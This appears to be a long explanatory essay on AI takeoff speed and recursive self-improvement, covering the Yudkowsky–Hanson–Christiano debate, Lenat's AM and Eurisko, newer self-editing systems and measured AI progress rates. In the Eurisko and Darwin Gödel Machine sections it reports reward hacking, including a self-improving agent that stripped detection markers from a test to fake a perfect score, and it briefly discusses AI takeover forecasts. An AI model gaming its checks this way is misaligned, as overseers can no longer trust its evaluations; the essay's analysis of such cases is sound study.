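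For that pile, k was 1.0006. The doublings took as long as two minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, and the reaction depended on them to keep going. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. A tiny change in the pile could therefore have made the reaction too fast for people to manage. Similarly, people might be able to manage an AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement, but not one that can rewrite its software overnight.

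A steady record can be a poor guide to what happens next. Every earlier rise in the pile's graph had flattened out, so somebody who looked only at that record would have expected the last one to do the same. Fermi knew it would not, because he had a theory of neutrons and could calculate k. Yudkowsky concedes that we have no comparable theory for minds, and says he offers the pile as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy.

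Hanson's account of mutually improving tools suggests an important difference between a nuclear chain reaction and AI self-improvement. Splitting one uranium atom doesn't make the next harder to split, so each fission causes about the same number of further fissions until the fuel runs low. But inventors use up the easy ideas first. Suppose an AI's first improvement leads to one 1.5 times as large, but this ratio falls by 10% each round. The gains grow for four rounds and then shrink, and they total about 20 times the first gain. During those four rounds, an observer couldn't distinguish this process from a real explosion just by watching the gains grow. They would also need to know how quickly ideas get harder to find, which we can't learn from a nuclear pile.

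### What Yudkowsky made of the same history in 2013

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restates the dispute as a disagreement about k. In what the paper calls the intelligence fizzle, k is below 1. If the return on thinking is only the natural logarithm of the amount done, a million units of work yield about 13.8 units of improvement, and adding those to the original million gives the same yield to several decimal places. Millions of copies of von Neumann would then achieve little more than one, and hardly anybody would pay to build them.

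In intelligence combustion, k is slightly above 1. The world economy has behaved like this for decades, as clever people have reinvested their discoveries and produced steady exponential growth. One AI would matter little beside seven billion people, so growth would rise gradually as AI became cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. In an intelligence explosion, the immediate return is far above 1, and a single AI uses its first gains to make further gains within days.

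Yudkowsky supported the third position with fossil evidence. If intelligence got exponentially harder to improve, later steps in human evolution should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor. By common datings, each step took one to two million years and added very roughly 450 cubic centimetres of brain. He called his own version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

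Taken at face value, the fossil record is evidence against the fizzle, at least up to the human level. It is weaker evidence for an explosion. Natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly in the later period, which would hide any increase in the difficulty of improving it. The evidence also comes only from the lineage that produced people able to study it. Brains may have stopped improving in other promising lineages, as they could have in ours at *Homo erectus*.

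Yudkowsky read economic history in nearly the opposite way to Hanson. Farming, science and computers all brought compound growth, but none of them let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve their low-level mental procedures. An AI could do all three, so past growth should understate what it could achieve. The economist Robert Lucas had warned in 1976 that a pattern in old data may disappear when the behaviour behind it changes. For the same reason, Yudkowsky wanted forecasters to model the underlying causes, but this leaves them very little data. Hanson's growth modes have the advantage of being testable against later figures, and those for 2019 count against them.

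### Was natural selection after the same thing as engineers?

In 2018 Paul Christiano replied to the ape comparison with an argument about what evolution had been selecting for. Chimpanzees survive by finding food, mating and dealing with other chimpanzees. Building technology or passing on complicated knowledge does little for them. If natural selection had hardly acted on those abilities, there could easily have been simple changes that would greatly improve them. Once the abilities became useful to our ancestors, the abilities improved quickly.

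Cattle are a helpful comparison. Wild cows gave enough milk for a calf, and farmers have since bred cows that give many times as much. Yields rose because farmers began selecting for milk, which nobody had done before, not because milk has a hidden threshold beyond which yields explode. Christiano argued that AI developers are like the farmers from the beginning, because they always want their systems to be more useful. They should find the simple improvements as they go, so that something slightly worse than each new AI already exists. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would then be worth much more to the economy than a chimpanzee is.

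According to *Changing selection pressures argument*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the argument that name in 2020. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides it into two claims. The first, that simple changes would have made apes much better at accumulating culture, is hard to deny, since something of the kind did happen. The second, that people will keep finding the equivalent changes in AI, is less certain. Developers have mostly trained language models to predict the next piece of text, and skills such as arithmetic appeared along the way. If nobody knows which ability matters most, developers may neglect it, as natural selection did.

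When he and Christiano argued in 2021, Yudkowsky likewise did not believe that people search so thoroughly that every powerful technique has a slightly weaker version already in use. Sometimes a machine doesn't work until somebody gets the last part right, as with the aeroplane before 1903. But how sudden that advance looks depends on what we measure. The first aeroplanes carried one or two people for short distances, and decades passed before flying made a noticeable difference to the economy.

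Christiano, who doubted in 2018 that takeoff would be fast, measured its speed by economic growth. In a slow takeoff, by his definition, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Hanson had argued against a fast takeoff in 2008, but he may have predicted one by this definition. Output has to grow by an average of 19% a year to double in four years, and he allowed only about three years between the first clear signs and annual doubling.

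*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a different reason for setting the ape comparison aside. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight genetic change carries over. When humans began to pass on what they had learned, they kept knowledge that earlier generations had lost, so progress was bound to speed up sharply. AI developers don't discard a model's learning after every small adjustment, and their models already start from humanity's written knowledge. That gain is therefore no longer available, although AIs might still find better ways of learning from each other than people have.

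### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky has kept his position. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that he co-wrote, says that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. It relies less on the comparison with apes than on evidence from AI itself. It says that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. This is direct evidence that AI need not stop at the human level. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times overnight, which isn't possible in medicine or politics. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book that Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2025, says that about two-thirds of the book retells a story he had mostly worked out between 2005 and 2008.

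In 2023, Hanson still argued that a lone AI could take over only if several unlikely assumptions were all true. He had expected software copies of human brains to come first, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that this expectation has held up poorly because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. His picture of a new economy full of human-like workers depends on that expectation, but his argument against a lone project taking over does not.

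Christiano's forecast has changed more. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post from 2026, reports that he now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. This is compatible with his argument about evolution, which implies that somewhat weaker systems will come before each powerful one, though perhaps only a few months before.

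## Programs built to improve themselves

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed in 2008 about Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could rewrite some of its own rules. By 2008, programmers had been trying to build self-improving programs for half a century. Their results are case reports, which can show that a kind of self-improvement is possible, and sometimes why a program stopped improving, but not what every later program will do.

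### The child machine

In 1950 Turing estimated how long it would take to write an intelligent program by hand. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate could produce about a billion digits in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He proposed instead writing a much simpler program that imitates a child's mind, and then teaching it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

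This would save a lot of work. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall points out that raising a child takes part of an adult's time for about twenty years. That is less than 1% of the 3,000 years of labour in Turing's direct approach.

Self-improvement was also one of seven topics in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave AI its name. John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out "activities which may best be described as self-improvement", and that some schemes for this already existed.

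Hall thought that AI researchers had instead spent the next fifty years programming the adult mind directly, and had built nearly everything except the ability to learn and grow. Today's language models are closer to Turing's child, but they train on tens of thousands of times as many words as a child hears. Most also stop learning when their developers release them.

### How AM found the prime numbers

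In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, completed AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematics. AM stored each concept as a form with labelled blanks, called slots, for things such as its definition, examples and generalisations. It began with simple concepts about sets and lists, and with 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for filling in slots and inventing new concepts.

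A heuristic could also propose a task, such as finding examples of a new concept, and attach reasons for doing it. AM rated each task by its reasons, kept the tasks in a list called an agenda, and worked on the highest-rated one.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces some of AM's discoveries step by step. When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic created a new concept for the overlap. AM arrived at the primes this way, after finding that some numbers, but not most, have only one pair of factors, as 7 has only 1 and 7. Another heuristic restricted an existing operation to an interesting special case. AM restricted addition to primes, found that the results were the even numbers, and so proposed Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

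Mathematicians had known all this for centuries, but AM had reached it from a starting point that did not include numbers. (It represented three as a list of three identical marks. Lenat supplied the name "numbers" when he saw what such lists were good for.)

### Heuristics that change heuristics

AM could not invent new heuristics, and its existing ones became less useful as it moved from sets to numbers. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* described his attempt to fix this. Eurisko stored its heuristics as concepts with slots, so they could work on each other just as they did on sets or numbers.

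One of Eurisko's heuristics recommended generalising anything that had succeeded many times. A heuristic called H12 qualified. It applied only when several conditions all held, so Eurisko made a version that applied when any one of them held. The new version passed its first check much more often but was no more useful, and Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, gave each one only some chance of being followed, and recorded how well they worked. It kept two of them permanently, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

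This is real self-improvement on a small scale, because Eurisko would waste less time on its next attempt to write a heuristic. But it could also go wrong in new ways. One new heuristic puzzled Lenat by quickly reaching a rating of 999 out of 1,000. It did this by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any safeguard he wrote, so he eventually put a small part of the program where they couldn't alter it.

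Eurisko could edit the code that controlled its own search, too, but those edits always produced bugs.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game from the Traveller series, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules were over a hundred pages long. Each ship had about 50 features with around 10 possible values each, which allowed roughly 10^50 different ships and even more possible fleets.

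Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules and gave Eurisko a sensible fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. It ended up with 96 ships, mostly slow ones with thick armour and many small weapons.

Most opponents at the 1981 national tournament had about twenty ships with huge guns. In a typical first exchange of fire, Eurisko's side lost about 15 ships and sank 5. That left it with 81 ships against 15, and after five exchanges the enemy had no ships left. Eurisko won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships.

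According to Lenat, Eurisko found loopholes in the rules rather than principles of naval warfare. For example, one rule was that a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit left 100.

Lenat steered Eurisko's search, though he wasn't simply feeding in an expert's tricks, since nobody on his side had played the game before. About every 12 hours of machine time, he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked, or about a hundred interventions over 1,300 hours. The journalist George Johnson likewise describes him reading the night's results each morning and weeding out mistakes. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The wins therefore don't show that a program could keep improving without a person to correct it.

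Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, but it did not find a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory.

### Why the programs stalled

In 1984, Lenat and Brown argued in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that much of AM's success came from how it represented concepts. AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by editing that code. For example, the definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got the definition of a list of lists, which also makes sense. Lisp and mathematics are so closely related that small edits like this often produced something meaningful.

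As AM built on its own discoveries, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and far fewer of its edits to them made sense. Heuristics were even harder to edit sensibly, because some had conditions or actions more than a page long. Lenat got Eurisko working by splitting each heuristic into dozens of specialised slots, which cut the typical piece of code from 60 lines to 3. But each new field needed new slots as well as new heuristics, with about one new slot for every seven heuristics that Eurisko found. A program like this can keep making discoveries only if it also keeps improving the language in which it describes its ideas.

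Haase, who rebuilt parts of both programs, found another cause. AM had gone from sets to numbers by using a heuristic called CANONIZE. AM could already distinguish equal lists from lists that were merely the same size. CANONIZE replaced every item in a list with the same mark, so that all lists of the same size became equal. But CANONIZE could recognise only a few kinds of relation between lists, and a row of identical marks gave it nothing further to work on. It therefore couldn't take AM from numbers to fractions in the same way, and AM used it only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program must be able to use its discoveries to make further ones.

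These explanations are plausible, but few people had tested them. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure of AI because researchers hadn't done the follow-up experiments needed to understand its successes and failures.

### The recovered source code

Such experiments may now be possible. When people asked Lenat for the programs in later decades, he said he hadn't kept copies. A few months after his death in 2023, a programmer found AM, Eurisko and files for Traveller in a public archive of old Stanford data, where a password had protected them during his lifetime. White_Flame describes the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* and adds that another user, seveno4, has run Eurisko "with almost no changes". In *EURISKO*, seveno4 gives instructions for starting it on a modern computer. Stanford's library also has a printout of AM's code,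 Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp* (1975).

Eurisko was a real program, and it still runs. seveno4 reports no discoveries from the new runs, so Eurisko's discoveries still need checking. Repeating the Traveller work without Lenat's hundred or so interventions would be especially useful. If a modern laptop runs Eurisko 1,000 times faster than Lenat's machine did, his 1,300 hours would take 78 minutes.

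### The bootstrap fallacy

Many researchers concluded from programs like these that unlimited self-improvement is impossible, and that every program that tries it will stop improving at a disappointingly low level. They called the belief that it could work the "bootstrap fallacy", after the idea of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps.

A program that Mike Perry wrote for his PhD in 1984 failed in this way. It had two copies of the same code, which we can call the doctor and the patient. The doctor changed the patient's heuristics and tested it on problems such as the travelling salesman. If the patient did better, it replaced the doctor and started on a new patient. Perry hoped for exponential growth, but after two or three rounds the doctor could find nothing more to improve.

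When the Extropians discussed this in 1999, one member suggested that Perry's program had got stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a very different design would be better. We can easily see that the program was stuck, but we might not notice if we, or a superintelligence, were stuck in the same way.

The same member pointed out that a cleverer program is usually more complicated, so it has a harder job improving itself. If each round makes a program 50% cleverer and 25% more complicated, its ability relative to the job rises by a fifth per round, or about sixfold over ten rounds. If the gains are instead 10% in cleverness and 20% in complexity, its relative ability falls by more than half over ten rounds. This is a useful way to think about Perry's failure, though a program may be able to improve one part of itself without understanding the rest.

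The record of failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if each attempt had a 26% chance of success, ten independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. The actual attempts weren't independent, since most used small sets of handwritten rules on small computers. AM's machine had about 1.2 megabytes of main memory, and the programming language took up more than half of that, according to White-flame's *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. The failures show that self-improvement doesn't start easily, but we can learn little from them about much larger programs that work differently.

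### Hall's universality of learning

Hall asks whether the bootstrap fallacy is really a fallacy. He looks for a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and calls it "universality" by analogy with universal computers. This universality of learning requires more than the ability to build an AI as good as oneself. If people can build an AI equal to a person, that AI can presumably build another equal to itself, and this could continue forever without any improvement.

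He also separates it from speed. He expected computers to run a human-level AI 1,000 times faster ten years after the first one appeared, so that it could do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. (This assumes speed doubles every year. If it doubled every two years, the AI would be 32 times faster and need more than a year.) Such an AI would be very powerful, but it might still be limited in what it could learn.

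Hall's first argument against universality comes from animals. Crows and chimpanzees learn, but what they can learn is clearly limited, and no chimpanzee will ever build a chimpanzee-level AI. People also learn fastest as children, then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. Hall argues that because no known mind improves itself without limit, anyone who thinks it possible should explain how. That is a fair demand, though no known mind has been able to edit or copy itself either.

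The argument from experience is based on the failures of programs built to improve themselves. Hall adds that AI systems before 2007 either learned from experience but only within a narrow area, or were general but relied on programmers for their knowledge.

A more theoretical argument is based on inductive bias. Any learner has to prefer some explanations to others, because infinitely many fit the same data. Someone who sees 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 will probably expect 32. But if we put dots around a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest possible number of regions goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 as we add dots. A strong preference for doubling helps us learn the first sequence quickly but misleads us about the second. The conclusion is that a fast learner must be narrow and a general learner must be slow, so no usable learner is universal. This rules out a learner that is equally fast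 at everything, but not one that starts with a weak bias and improves it through experience.

### Hall's arguments for universality

On the other side, Hall begins with algorithmic probability, Solomonoff's method of prediction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. In theory, it finds any regularity in any sequence. No computer can carry it out fully, but there seems to be no barrier to ever better approximations, so learning has no fixed theoretical limit. This matters little in practice because the computation required grows so fast. There are about 10^30 programs 100 bits long, and each extra bit doubles the number.

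He next compares learning with reproduction. No factory can build a copy of itself, and we might think the task impossible if living cells didn't do it all the time. Perhaps a mind could build new concepts by some similarly general method. The comparison is a reason not to give up too soon, but it doesn't show what the method would be.

Evolution is a closer parallel to a program that improves itself. Like AM, it searches for useful changes and then for further changes to the result, so it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall thinks it must have a way of keeping the search manageable as organisms grow more complex, which programmers might copy. But evolution worked very slowly and across vast numbers of organisms, so its method might take too much time or computation for programmers to use, even if they understood it.

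Hall also notes that many of us feel no fixed limit to what we could learn with enough time, though he admits that we may be unable to notice our limits.

In his argument from human uniqueness, Hall thinks humans have been so much more successful than chimpanzees and Neanderthals that we must differ from them in kind, and that a general ability to learn would explain our success. There were about 100,000 chimpanzees, and people have that many babies in roughly eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, and they disappeared from Europe within 6,000 years of our arrival.

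It would, but so would Hanson's explanation that our ancestors became better at copying each other's discoveries. The contrast with Neanderthals has also become less sharp. Geneticists have since found that most people outside Africa inherited between 1% and 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so the two groups were similar enough to have children together.

### Could a machine imitate the scientific community?

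Hall thought the scientific community provided the most compelling argument for universality. A scientist can learn only so much before she dies, and she may be stuck with a theory she learned as a student. The community has neither problem, because new members replace old ones and some of them try ideas that everyone else rejects. Hall saw no upper limit to what science can learn. If we can build a machine as intelligent as a person, we can also build one that imitates the whole community, and this second machine would be universal.

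This is a good reply to the argument from inductive bias, because people with different biases can explore different possibilities. It works less well for copies of one AI, which may all miss the same possibilities, so developers would have to make the copies differ in useful ways.

Science hasn't stopped yet, but its history doesn't show that learning has no limit. Hall also cites the exponential growth of science as a case of self-improvement, but the number of scientists grew enormously over the same period. Without new recruits, the same process might have slowed.

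Hall suspected that the average person falls just short of universality. He thought a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and that this fits with roughly 1% of people becoming scientists or engineers. On this view, a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might do a lot of work without ever taking off, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. These numbers are shaky, because only about 0.4% of people have an IQ of 140 or more on the usual scale, and the number of scientists depends on how many jobs there are. Hall himself says that IQ tests don't directly measure the ability to innovate.

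If he is right about the average person, his conclusion is also less comforting than he suggests. He concludes that if human intelligence is universal, we can in theory understand anything that any other universal learner can, so machines will differ from us only in quantity. But the argument he relies on is about a community, and a community can know things that no member understands. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills well over 10,000 pages, and probably none of them has checked all of it. So Hall's argument doesn't establish Corbin's claim, which was about one person.

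Hall expected a slow takeoff because AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before they could improve without limit. He estimated that one human-level AI would need one of the world's ten or so fastest supercomputers. If 10,000 simulated scientists shared that machine, each would get 53 minutes of thinking a year. But he thought mature software might need only 10 to 100 trillion operations a second. One modern AI chip can do more than that, and developers can copy a trained AI, so a community might form almost as soon as the first such AI exists.

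### AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and their successors

Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", since writing programs was one of the things AI did worst. Programming was instead among the first skilled jobs in which language models became useful. These models also largely removed the obstacle that stopped AM, whose edits to a page of code mostly produced nonsense. A model trained on a great deal of code can make a sensible change to a program of that length.

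Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs for a problem, uses Gemini models to change them, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from researchers at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and elsewhere, is a programming agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions, any of which it can return to. In 2026, TTT-Discover went beyond AlphaEvolve by also training the language model during the search, and DGM-Hyperagents extended the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the agent rewrite its procedure for making changes.

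| System | What it changes | What stays fixed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Programs for a given problem, and some of its own prompts | The language models, the search method and the scoring | One routine for training Gemini became 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own tools and working methods | The language model, the rules for choosing a version to edit, and the tests | From 20% to 50% on a set of programming tasks, in 80 rounds |
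| TTT-Discover (2026) | Solutions to one problem, and the model's weights while it works on that problem | The training method and the scoring | Up to twice as fast as earlier programs for some graphics chips |
| DGM-Hyperagents (2026) | Its own code, including how it makes changes | The language model and the tests | Improvement in fields outside programming, some of which carried over from one field to another |

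Yampolskiy counts a program as recursively self-improving only if it improves its own ability to improve, and in 2015 he knew of none that worked. AlphaEvolve meets this standard only weakly. It cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and a later Gemini can run a better AlphaEvolve, but halving the training time would take 69 such cuts in a row, and each round takes months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to recursive self-improvement. When its developers had the original agent do all the editing, the gains tapered off sooner, so the improved agents were better at making improvements. When they let it edit only its latest version, one bad change could hold back everything after it. This supports Hall's view that in science an idea that looks poor at first may later lead to progress. DGM-Hyperagents is more recursive still, since it can improve the procedure that Perry and Lenat had to write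 themselves.

It's harder to say whether these systems level off. Eighty rounds are too few to tell, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had mostly caught up with good agents that people had already written for similar models. Some problems also have limited room for improvement. In one problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős, the aim is to make a certain number as small as possible. People had got it down to 0.380927, AlphaEvolve reached 0.380924 and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. Mathematicians have proved that it can't go below 0.379005, so even a perfect method could reduce it by only another half a percent.

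The new programs also share a weakness with Eurisko. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine asked it to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims. Like the Eurisko heuristic that put its name on other heuristics' discoveries, it had improved its rating without doing better work. A self-improving program is limited by its tests, and it is much easier to write a good test for fast code than for good research.

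Three of the four systems do not change the language model itself, and TTT-Discover retrains it for only one problem at a time. People and AI systems still have to work together in a laboratory for months to produce a better general model.

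## Measured rates of progress in computing and AI

Hanson asked in 1998 whether computers had doubled in speed any faster as the number of chip researchers grew, but nobody on the Extropians list had figures. Economists have since collected them, and other researchers have begun to measure how fast AI improves.

### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) answered Hanson's question most fully in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as a technology's yearly growth rate divided by the number of people researching it. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, so they assumed steady growth of 35% a year. To count researchers, they added up the research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of American men with a degree.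 This gives the number of people the money could have hired at that income, although some of it bought equipment.

By 2014 the number of chip researchers was 18 times as high as in 1971, but chips were still doubling about every two years. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Hanson was right that more researchers had not shortened the doubling time. The factor is the same in the journal version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020).

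The exact factor depends on whose spending we count. It was 8 on the narrowest count of the whole industry, 26 on the broadest, and 347 for Intel alone. But Intel was a young company in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research, so its figure mostly reflects its own growth.

These figures also give a value for f, the factor by which the research needed for each doubling grows in Yudkowsky's example of computers designing faster computers. Chips doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. If research effort rose 18-fold over that period, each doubling took about 14% more research than the last, so f was 1.14. The example leads to an explosion when f is below 2. At 1.14, speed becomes infinite after about 4.7 years, compared with four years if doublings never get harder.

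So the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find gives some support to Yudkowsky's example. Sullivan's point that engineers use old chips to design new ones would raise f, because the 18-fold figure leaves out the help engineers got from better computers. But for f to reach 2, that help would have had to make each researcher about 165,000 times as productive. The example also leaves out the physical delays in making and testing chips, which is a more serious problem.

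Chips were also the most favourable case that Bloom and colleagues found. The last column of this table gives f, calculated from their estimates of how quickly returns diminish.

| What improved | Yearly fall in research productivity | Research each doubling takes, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 1.14 times |
| Sales of US companies, over three decades | 11.1% | 2.1 times |
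| Productivity of the US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 11 times |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 23 to 150 times |

At these rates, chip research becomes a thousand times harder after about 51 doublings, but research to raise the productivity of the whole economy becomes that much harder after only about three. AIs that sped up all research equally could therefore transform computing long before they had a similar effect on farming.

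Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, objects that nobody should expect doublings to stay equally easy. By its figures, the latest doubling raised chip density from 32 million to 64 million times its 1970 level and took 25 times as many researchers as the first. Each researcher therefore added over a million times more density than in the first doubling. For takeoff, though, doublings are probably a better measure than density added, because AI test scores have tended to rise by a similar amount each time developers multiply computing power by the same factor.

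### Jumps ahead of the trend

A steady trend can still end in a sudden jump. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched the history of technology for such jumps and found ten clear cases in which one event brought more progress than a century at the earlier rate would have. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship.

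We can't use these cases to estimate how often technologies jump, because the researchers looked mainly at technologies that people had already suggested as likely examples. The jumps also had different causes, since the bomb used a new physical process while the *Great Eastern*'s owners paid for a much bigger ship. An AI company could likewise get ahead by spending far more than its rivals on one model, but rivals with enough money could then catch up.

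### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person and give the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
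|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%.

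Over the whole series since 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In the January table it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on AI forecasts, puts the most recent doubling at four months. Over a year, the horizon grows about threefold with a doubling time of seven months, eightfold with four months, and 17-fold with 89 days.

Progress on this measure has clearly sped up, but the faster trend began when AI was still doing little AI research, so self-improvement probably didn't start it. The measure may also make an ordinary improvement look dramatic, since small gains in reliability greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

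A model with a 12-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, so it can't necessarily replace a person for that long. Real jobs also involve colleagues, changing instructions and results that are hard to check. METR warned in May 2026 that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. We therefore can't use the series to tell whether progress sped up again during 2026, when AI began to do more of the research.

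### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. Individual tests become useless once models get nearly everything right, but the index can keep tracking progress as long as researchers add harder ones. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026.

That is a rise of about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year since then. According to Epoch, growth sped up around April 2024 to about 15 points a year. The index rose at roughly that rate in 2026, with no clear sign of a further acceleration.

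*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the index rises by about 15 points when the computing power used to train a model grows tenfold. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency should have the same effect, since better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. The paper cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these make a 12- to 15-fold annual gain, which would add 16 to 18 points a year to the index, close to the actual rise.

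By these figures, more than half of the progress came from bigger computers. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would rise by only about 7 points a year.

The index has the same problem as chess ratings, since its linear rise corresponds to exponential growth in computing power. A one-point gain may also help a research team much more at 165 than it did at 125. We have to look at what researchers do with AI to learn whether it is speeding up its own development.

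### AI at work on AI

According to Anthropic's own account, *When AI builds itself*, its staff wrote code and documents themselves from 2021 to 2023. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that account, reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent.

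Anthropic also reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research. An agent may write 300 lines where a person would have written 50, and much of the extra code may be tests that people previously didn't write.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are more relevant but less reliable. Anthropic's researchers thought Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. These estimates can be badly wrong. A 2025 METR study found that AI had made experienced programmers slower.

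Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison is closer to what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about, because choosing what to try next is part of the thinking that a better computer mouse doesn't improve. However, Anthropic sells Claude and ran the comparison itself.

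The economics blog Noahpinion gives a very different impression of the same period. Its author thinks that AI at or above the human level is certainly here, but that the world remains much the same apart from a boom in data centres. He and Anthropic could both be right. AI might be improving quickly at writing and testing programs while companies are still working out how to use it, or while it remains bad at work where success is harder to check.

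Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish between narrow abilities, which help improve AI, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow abilities can accelerate even if broad ones do not, so the start of a takeoff might not show up in economic statistics.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would continue to speed up without more researchers or computers. This depends on whether AI makes research easier more quickly than the remaining improvements get harder.

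We can estimate how fast improvements in AI software get harder to find by comparing progress with research effort. Algorithmic efficiency, the number of staff at leading AI companies and the number of chips available to them for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. If research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles, f is 2. AI software would then be on the dividing line in Yudkowsky's example, and far less favourable to an intelligence explosion than chips.

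In that example, AIs that are twice as fast do twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much one extra point on Epoch's index helps researchers. Algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to gain one point, and the next point is then about 15% harder to get. If a point makes research 15% more productive, the two effects cancel and progress keeps the same pace. If it adds more than 15% to research productivity, each point arrives sooner than the last.

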